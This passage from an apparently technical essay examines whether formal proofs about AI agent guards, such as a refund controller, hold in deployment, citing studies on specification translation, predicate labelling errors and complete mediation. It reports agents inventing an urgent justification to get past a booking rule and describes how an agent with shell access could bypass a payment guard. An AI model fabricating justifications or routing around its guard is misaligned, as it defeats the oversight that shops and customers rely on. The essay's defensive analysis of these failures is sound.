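requires that, at every request, the probability of a payment at that step or one of the next six is at least 99%. If the supervisor approves at each step with probability 1/2, the two-state controller pays within seven steps with probability 1 − 1/2⁷, about 99.2%, and satisfies the rule. With a limit of six steps it would fail, at 98.4%. If the supervisor approves with probability 0.4 instead, the controller needs ten steps to reach 99%.

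The everyday rule is also ambiguous. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the supervisor leaves on the first day and never returns. On average, the agent then pays about 99% of requests, but in any single run it pays either all of them or none. A designer who cares about every year's customers should set a requirement on the proportion of requests paid within each run. Such a requirement is not ω-regular, although a finite-state controller can satisfy it.

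Checking a given controller takes little computation. A program such as Storm solves a set of linear equations, as it does for Lexpop's controllers. Finding a controller can be much harder. Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues proved in 2006 that no algorithm can decide in general whether any controller exists that meets a given PCTL formula, even if the controller sees the complete state, because these formulas can place conditions on all the branches that might follow a choice. The problem is easy if the requirement is a single probability of reaching a goal and the controller sees everything, but it becomes undecidable again if some of the state is hidden.

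A language model that samples its replies may treat two identical requests differently by chance, and so violate the HyperLTL formula for the name rule even if names have no influence. The rule should instead require that the probability of payment stay the same when only the name changes. Probabilistic extensions of HyperLTL can express this, but checking it requires a probabilistic model of the agent, which nobody has for a large language model. A shop would therefore have to send the same requests many times under different names and compare the results, which gives statistical evidence rather than a proof.

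### Knowledge

Some rules concern what participants can know. Epistemic temporal logic expresses them by adding an operator K, for "knows", to LTL. If a stands for "approval is present", then "K_agent a" means that approval is present in every run that looks the same to the agent so far. The logic treats each participant as a perfect reasoner who forgets nothing and knows how the system works.

For a deterministic controller, the rule that the agent may pay only if it *knows* that approval is present is equivalent to the rule that it may pay only if approval is present. If the controller pays in one run, it also pays in every run that looks the same to it. If it never pays without approval, approval must be present in all of those runs, so the controller knows that approval is present whenever it pays.

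The K operator becomes useful when a requirement concerns what other people know. "The customer must never find out about the fraud flag" is G ¬K_customer flag, and "a refused customer eventually learns that the case is closed" is G(refused → F K_customer closed). HyperLTL can also compare runs, but Finkbeiner reports that HyperLTL and LTL with K can each express properties that the other cannot. Adding QPTL's markers to HyperLTL produces a logic that can express everything in both, and model checking remains decidable.

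The difficulty of synthesis depends on how many participants the specification refers to. Van der Meyden and Vardi showed in 1998 that for rules about a single agent's knowledge, synthesis has the same worst-case complexity as LTL synthesis. With several participants who see different things, synthesis is undecidable in general, as in the distributed case. The customer in the fraud example only observes, but the rule has the form "for every run there is another", and HyperLTL synthesis is also undecidable in general for rules of that form.

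### Rules that nobody has formalized

No one has written a formal specification of "do not mislead the customer". LTL can express the rule as G ¬m, where m is true whenever a message misleads, but no one has a reliable test for m. Xiao and colleagues attribute ContrAgent's failures to roughly the same problem. They describe the unsafe sessions it missed on the R-Judge benchmark as semantic rather than procedural and want a separate content check for such cases. On τ²-bench they included only the 37 policy rules that depend on tool names, arguments and the order of calls. They left out rules that are precise but need facts from the shop's database, which ContrAgent's predicates can't refer to.

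*Natural Synthesis* reports that models designed circuits from English descriptions about as well as from formulas. But the descriptions name every input and output signal, as in one for a detector that must report when all clients have finished. The translator is given the vocabulary and has to find the right temporal operators.

The opposing argument is that a single proposition m leaves out the structure of the requirement. Whether a message misleads depends on what it says, what the agent knows, and what the customer will believe after reading it. It may also depend on how the run compares with one in which the agent mentioned a fee that it actually left out. On this view, the rule needs operators for knowledge and quantifiers over runs, and treating it as one fact leaves a classifier to solve the whole problem.

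Richer logic does help, because it can replace a hard judgment with easier ones. Part of the rule is "never say that the refund has been sent unless a payment has been made", which LTL can express with the weak until operator:

¬s W p,

where s means that a message says the refund has been sent. (A shop with repeat customers would need to track each refund separately.) The payment record settles p. Recognizing s still requires understanding language, but it is a narrower task than recognizing deception. A logic of knowledge could similarly separate lies from honest mistakes. Each such step leaves smaller questions about the meaning of a text, and no temporal operator can answer them. The remaining gap is therefore mainly one of vocabulary.

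A finite-state controller can avoid the gap by sending only approved messages instead of free text. If there are twenty messages, a person can decide when each one would be misleading, and these decisions become ordinary safety rules. A model checker can then prove that the controller never sends a message in a situation the person ruled out. Customers with unusual questions would get one of the twenty messages or be referred to a human colleague.

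## Whether a proof about the controller holds in use

A model checker proves a statement about a controller and a model of its environment. For the refund agent, the proof covers eight product states. It tells a customer something about the actual shop only if four further statements are true:

- The specification says what the shop's managers meant.
- The predicates report truly what happened.
- The environment model covers what the world does.
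- The controller sees every action that matters.

Dickson's objection that proofs concern symbols and not the world applies to all four. But the gaps between proof and world differ in size, and researchers have measured some of them.

### Whether the specification says what people meant

The refund controller with one memory state pays all weekend although nobody has asked for money. Its proof is valid but doesn't rule this out, because the designer forgot a rule. Designers now often use language models to write the rules as formulas, which adds the risk that a formula doesn't mean the same thing as the text it was meant to express.

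*Natural Synthesis* measures this risk for hardware. Schmitt and colleagues wrote an English description for each of the 57 families of circuit specifications, at the largest size in the synthesis competition. The competition supplies the correct formulas, so they could check the translations. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated each description into the competition's specification language, with up to three attempts to repair the syntax. A program then had 30 minutes to prove each translation equivalent to the correct formula or different from it. These are averages over three runs:

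| Outcome of the translation | Descriptions, out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Syntax still broken after three attempts | 12.7 |
| Proved equivalent to the correct formula | 9.3 |
| Proved different from the correct formula | 8.7 |
| Undecided when the time ran out | 26.3 |

Almost half of the translations on which the program reached a verdict were different. Not all of these differences are errors, because an English sentence can be ambiguous and the model may have chosen a stricter reading.

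Gemini next designed a circuit from each of its translations, and a model checker tested every circuit against both the translated specification and the correct one. On average, 33.7 circuits per run met the translation, 30.0 met the correct specification and 25.7 met both. About eight circuits per run were therefore proved against the translation but not against the correct specification. These are nearly a quarter of the circuits that a designer relying on the translation would have accepted, though some may be correct circuits that the checker could not verify in time. The designer would also have rejected about four circuits per run that met the correct specification but not the translation.

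Gemini did slightly better when it skipped the translation and designed circuits directly from the English text, with 31.7 meeting the correct specification. It had solved 38.3 when given the correct formulas. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that shifts in meaning are not the dominant problem. That conclusion is reasonable for engineers who will inspect the result, but a shop that relies on the proof needs every translation to be right. The English descriptions also named every signal, which made them much more exact than most company policies.

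Dantas and colleagues report that language models produce syntactically valid LTL for agents' instructions more than 90% of the time. They found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% in open-ended domains.

In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) built a guard that turns a company manual, such as the rules for booking business trips, into LTL formulas and constraints on the arguments of tool calls. One language model translates the manual. Another writes sample sessions and labels each as compliant or not, and a program looks for sessions where the formulas and labels disagree. A third model settles the remaining disputes. Anand and colleagues say that agreement between the formulas and labels does not prove that the translation "captures every requirement correctly".

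They also had several models write the specification while the agent and the tasks stayed the same. The agent here ran on Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model, and the figures estimate how likely it was to complete a task correctly three times in a row:

| Model that wrote the specification | Software operations | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 38% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet | 9% | 25% |
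| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 wrote the best of these specifications for one manual and the worst for the other, although all of them went through the same checking loop. The choice of specification mattered less for an agent on a stronger model, Gemma 4, whose results ranged from 68% to 79% for the first manual and from 32% to 35% for the second.

A translation can also be too strict, and some tests would miss this. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for agents that work with medical records into Cedar, Amazon's rule language. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. A program checked the translation for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, but only another language model judged whether the translation kept the policy's meaning.

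Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the new rules. Of 300 runs on ordinary tasks with the hand-coded guard already in place, 86 included an attempt to change a record, and the new rules blocked 85 of those runs. Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to better coverage of the policy. Two rules accounted for much of the blocking. One requires confirmation before every change, and the other requires the agent to restate who the patient is. The agents may well have broken both. But the experiment measured only how often the rules blocked a run and didn't test whether agents could still do their work, so an overly strict translation of the policy would have scored just as well. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers switch off guards that get in the way.

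Proving that a checker matches its formal specification does not catch errors made in translating the policy into that specification. In *interwhen* (2026), a language model writes a specification from the policy, then a checker and a Lean proof that the checker matches the specification. One of its examples tests whether a refund goes to a permitted destination, the rule that Claude broke in the PayPal case. If the model misreads which destinations the policy permits, Lean will confirm that the checker matches the mistaken specification.

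According to *NOMOS* (2026), existing systems check their translations by manual review, by testing whether the rules cover each clause and follow from it, or by running tests that a language model has generated. Some researchers have one model translate the formula back into English and another compare the result with the original. *Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) warns that no automated system can confirm a translation of mathematics with high certainty, and that human experts can need time to find the error in a plausible one.

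Comparing two formal versions of the same text is more promising. *MANTRA* (2026) builds a model of a manual's workflow and a separate set of checks, then uses a constraint solver to search for a short session on which they disagree. People can judge a single session more easily than a formula. For example, if one version of the refund specification lacked the open-request rule, the solver could return a session in which the agent pays an approved refund that nobody requested. A manager would see at once that this is wrong. The method misses any mistake that both versions share.

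### Whether the predicates report truly what happened

A program can read a tool's name or a refund amount without error, but other facts appear only in the conversation. *PolicyGuard* (2026) lists requirements such as "user explicitly confirmed the booking" and reports that they make up a substantial share of company policies. Deciding whether such a requirement has been met usually takes a language model.

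Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, measured how often language models get such facts right. In their monitor, TRAC, a model reads each step of an agent's log and labels which propositions hold, and a program then works out what the rest of the run must satisfy. They prove that TRAC's verdicts are correct if the labels are perfect. Across six models, the labels were 98% to 99% accurate in a simulated science laboratory, 87% to 99% in a cooking game and 77% to 79% in a logistics task. A model with seven billion parameters did as well there as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

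Still, small models that only labeled facts for TRAC found violations more reliably than the largest models did when they judged whole logs. When smaller models had to decide whether one event had followed another, their accuracy began to fall once the events were about ten steps apart. TRAC does not lose accuracy with distance, but every labeling error carries through to its result.

Even rare errors add up. If each step has an independent probability e of a wrong label, the probability of at least one wrong label in n steps is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ:

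| Errors per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

A rule that something must never happen has to hold at every step. If the probability of an error that breaks the rule stays above some fixed positive value at each step, a run that never ends will break it with probability one.

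How much damage the errors do depends on how rare the event is. Suppose a language model reads the supervisor's messages and tells the refund controller whether approval is present. At each step approval is present with probability q. The model reports an absent approval as present with probability e and misses a present one with probability m. In *waiting*, the controller pays at the first reported approval, so the share of payments without a real approval is

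(1 − q)e / ((1 − q)e + q(1 − m)).

If both error rates are 1% and approval is present in half of the steps, 1% of payments lack approval. If approval is present in only 1% of the steps, half of payments lack it. In both cases the controller follows its table, and the proof of the approval rule remains valid for the labels that the controller receives.

A designer can make the more harmful error rarer by accepting more of the other. If the model reports approval only at high confidence, e might fall to 0.01% while m rises to 20%. The share of payments made without approval then drops to about 1.2%, and the average wait is 123 steps instead of the 100 with perfect labels. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) reports the same kind of trade-off for monitors that use learned predicates, where a threshold determines how many violations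 they catch and how many false alarms they raise.

Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misreads a certain phrase will probably misread it again, so even if most sessions contain no error, a fraudster who discovers the phrase can get a payment every time. It is safer to take approval from a button that only the supervisor can press, because the controller can then check a database entry instead of relying on the model to interpret a message.

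Whether a check works also depends on who supplies the fact being checked. In one of Anand and colleagues' tests, the manual allowed business class on short flights only for an urgent reason, and the booking tool's rejection message included this rule. Agents without a guard often then invented an urgent reason. A predicate that only checks whether the agent's call contains a reason would be true in that case. MENTOR's rule accepts the reason only if the user gave it in the original request.

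MENTOR uses a language model to label requests and free-text tool results, and whether the guard works can depend on which model is used. With GPT-4.1 as the labeler, an agent succeeded three times in a row on 80% of a set of tasks called Sneaky Sasquatch. The rate was between 2% and 7% with each of five open-weight labelers that had no special training, and 68% with a small open-weight model that Anand and colleagues had trained for the job. The choice of labeler made little difference on the online-shop tasks.

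Structured data can also mislead. Anand and colleagues found that one benchmark's patient-registration tool ignored the insurance status and other details the agent entered and returned a stored correct answer, and the benchmark's scorer checked only that answer. In 68% of the runs the scorer counted as successes for an unguarded Qwen3 agent, the agent had entered details that contradicted its own earlier lookups.

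### Whether the environment model covers what the world does

Every proof about an agent also relies on assumptions about how tools and people behave. *Soteria* (2026) presents a system that checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. The verifier Dafny proves that every tool call is valid, that the plan can't get stuck and that every run the plan permits follows the policy. These proofs rely on a contract for each tool, which states what must hold before a call and what will hold afterwards. If a payment tool's contract specifies one transfer per call, but the real tool sends the money again after a network failure, a verified plan can pay a customer twice.

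A designer who doesn't know how the environment behaves might have the agent learn from experience. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that such learning can't give a general guarantee. Their central example has two possible worlds. In a version adapted to the refund service, a request is stuck, and the agent can remind the supervisor by email or by chat. In world A, each email has a small probability p of producing approval, and each chat message has the same probability of making the supervisor close the case for good. In world B, the effects are reversed. In both worlds, a reminder otherwise changes nothing.

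However small p is, an agent in world A that keeps sending emails eventually gets approval with probability 1, and one that keeps sending chat messages eventually loses the case with probability 1. If p is one in a million and the agent practices with 100,000 reminders, there is about a 90% chance that it never sees a reaction. It then can't tell the two worlds apart and has to guess which one it is in.

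The number of samples that the agent needs follows from this. Let δ be the highest acceptable probability of learning a bad policy. After N reminders, the agent has seen no reaction with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, and in that case it fails at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Therefore ½(1 − p)ᴺ can be at most δ, which gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 10%, this is 1,609 reminders if p is one in a thousand and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since the agent doesn't know p, it can't be certain that any finite number is enough.

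Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every LTL formula whose truth cannot always be settled within a fixed number of steps. For such formulas, no learning algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy with high probability in every environment after a bounded number of samples. The result covers safety formulas as well as liveness formulas, since the guarantee also fails in the same two worlds for "never let the supervisor close the case". When Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms, the number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as they lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001.

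The theorem does not affect the proof of the approval rule, because the refund controller follows that rule whatever the supervisor does. Whether the controller fulfils its duty to pay, however, depends on how its environment responds. Lexpop avoids the problem by starting from a complete model of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning avoids it by discounting future rewards. With a discount of 0.995 per step, a reward 5,000 steps away counts for about a hundred-billionth of an immediate one, so errors about the distant future have little effect on the total the agent maximizes.

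One reply is to set a finite horizon, because the theorem also shows that formulas settled within a fixed number of steps are learnable. Many agent sessions are short. In some of Anand and colleagues' experiments, agents could make at most 40 tool calls, so every rule about such a session is settled by the fortieth call. For a service that runs for years, the guarantee would hold only up to the horizon.

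Another approach is to know something about p in advance. Yang and colleagues cite a 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues that gives a guarantee if the designer declares the smallest transition probability in the environment. Nobody can determine this number for a human supervisor. A 2019 algorithm by Ashok and colleagues gives a weaker guarantee. It runs within a time budget and then reports a bound on how far its policy may be from optimal, but this bound may be too loose to be informative.

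Robust synthesis looks for one controller that works in every model in a set, without identifying the true one, as Lexpop's robust training does for a finite family. In the two-world example, any reminder that has an effect brings approval in exactly one of the worlds. The probabilities of success in world A and world B therefore sum to 1 for every policy that keeps sending reminders, so the lower one can't exceed one half. A tool given both worlds would report this limit, and the designer would know to ask for more information before deploying the agent. Reactive synthesis uses an even larger set, because the environment may do anything the assumptions allow. Neither guarantee applies if the real environment lies outside the set.

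Checking a proof's assumptions during use can reveal when they fail. ContrAgent does this with a separate automaton for the assumption. But no finite run can refute the assumption GF a (that a occurs infinitely often), so a monitor could never show that the supervisor has gone. A designer can instead monitor a stricter assumption, such as "an approval arrives within three days of every request", and hand the case to another person when it fails.

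Records of past use can also put an upper limit on p. If N independent cases pass without a failure, p is below roughly 3/N with 95% confidence, so 3,000 approved requests in a row suggest that p is below 0.1%. The limit never reaches zero, and it applies only while the supervisor, the software and the customers stay the same.

### Whether the controller sees every action that matters

The refund guard can enforce the approval rule only if every payment passes through it. Security engineers call this complete mediation, meaning that every action a rule covers must be checked before it takes effect. The tools often don't check the rules themselves. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes booking and shop tools that carry out any call with well-formed arguments, even if the company's policy forbids it. The tools raise no error, so neither the agent nor the company notices the violation.

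Complete mediation depends on how the whole system is set up. If the agent can run shell commands and find the password for the payment service, it can pay without calling the refund tool. The gateway should therefore hold the password instead of the agent. The guard's program and records must also be out of the agent's reach. Mondl and colleagues run their rules outside the language model's context so that text written by an attacker can't change them, and they block the agent's actions whenever the rule engine fails. If the guard let calls through during a fault, mediation would no longer be complete.

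The guard has to check the complete action. One version of MENTOR prevents the language model from generating forbidden tool names and argument values as it writes a call. Because it restricts each argument separately, the model can still combine two permitted values into a forbidden call, so MENTOR checks the finished call again. Facts can also change after the check. If a supervisor can withdraw approval for a payment, the payment system has to confirm that the approval still holds when it sends the money.

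Checking a tool's result is no substitute for checking the call before it runs. Xiao and colleagues note that their guard can hide a result from the agent but cannot undo what the tool has done.

The guard must also track relevant actions by others. If an employee pays a waiting customer by hand and the guard doesn't record the payment, the guard stays in *waiting* and permits the agent to pay again at the next approval. The proof of the open-request rule covers only payments that go through the agent, but the shop has other ways to pay out money.

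A software setting can also end a guarantee. MENTOR normally blocks an agent from ending a session while a duty is open, but in some of the experiments it stopped doing so after 25 tool calls. A limit like this is sensible because an agent that can't fulfil a duty would otherwise never finish. With the limit, the guarantee is only that the agent fulfils its duties or makes 25 calls, and a proof about the deployed system has to use this weaker property.

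Guards on tool calls do not cover what an agent tells people, as the attacks that ContrAgent missed showed. Anand and colleagues therefore consider MENTOR unsuitable for tasks that require conversation with a human. An agent's statements can have real consequences, and Alamdari and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada was held responsible for false statements by its chatbot. If a refund agent promises a customer money that the policy does not allow, it breaks no rule about payments, but the shop may still owe the money.
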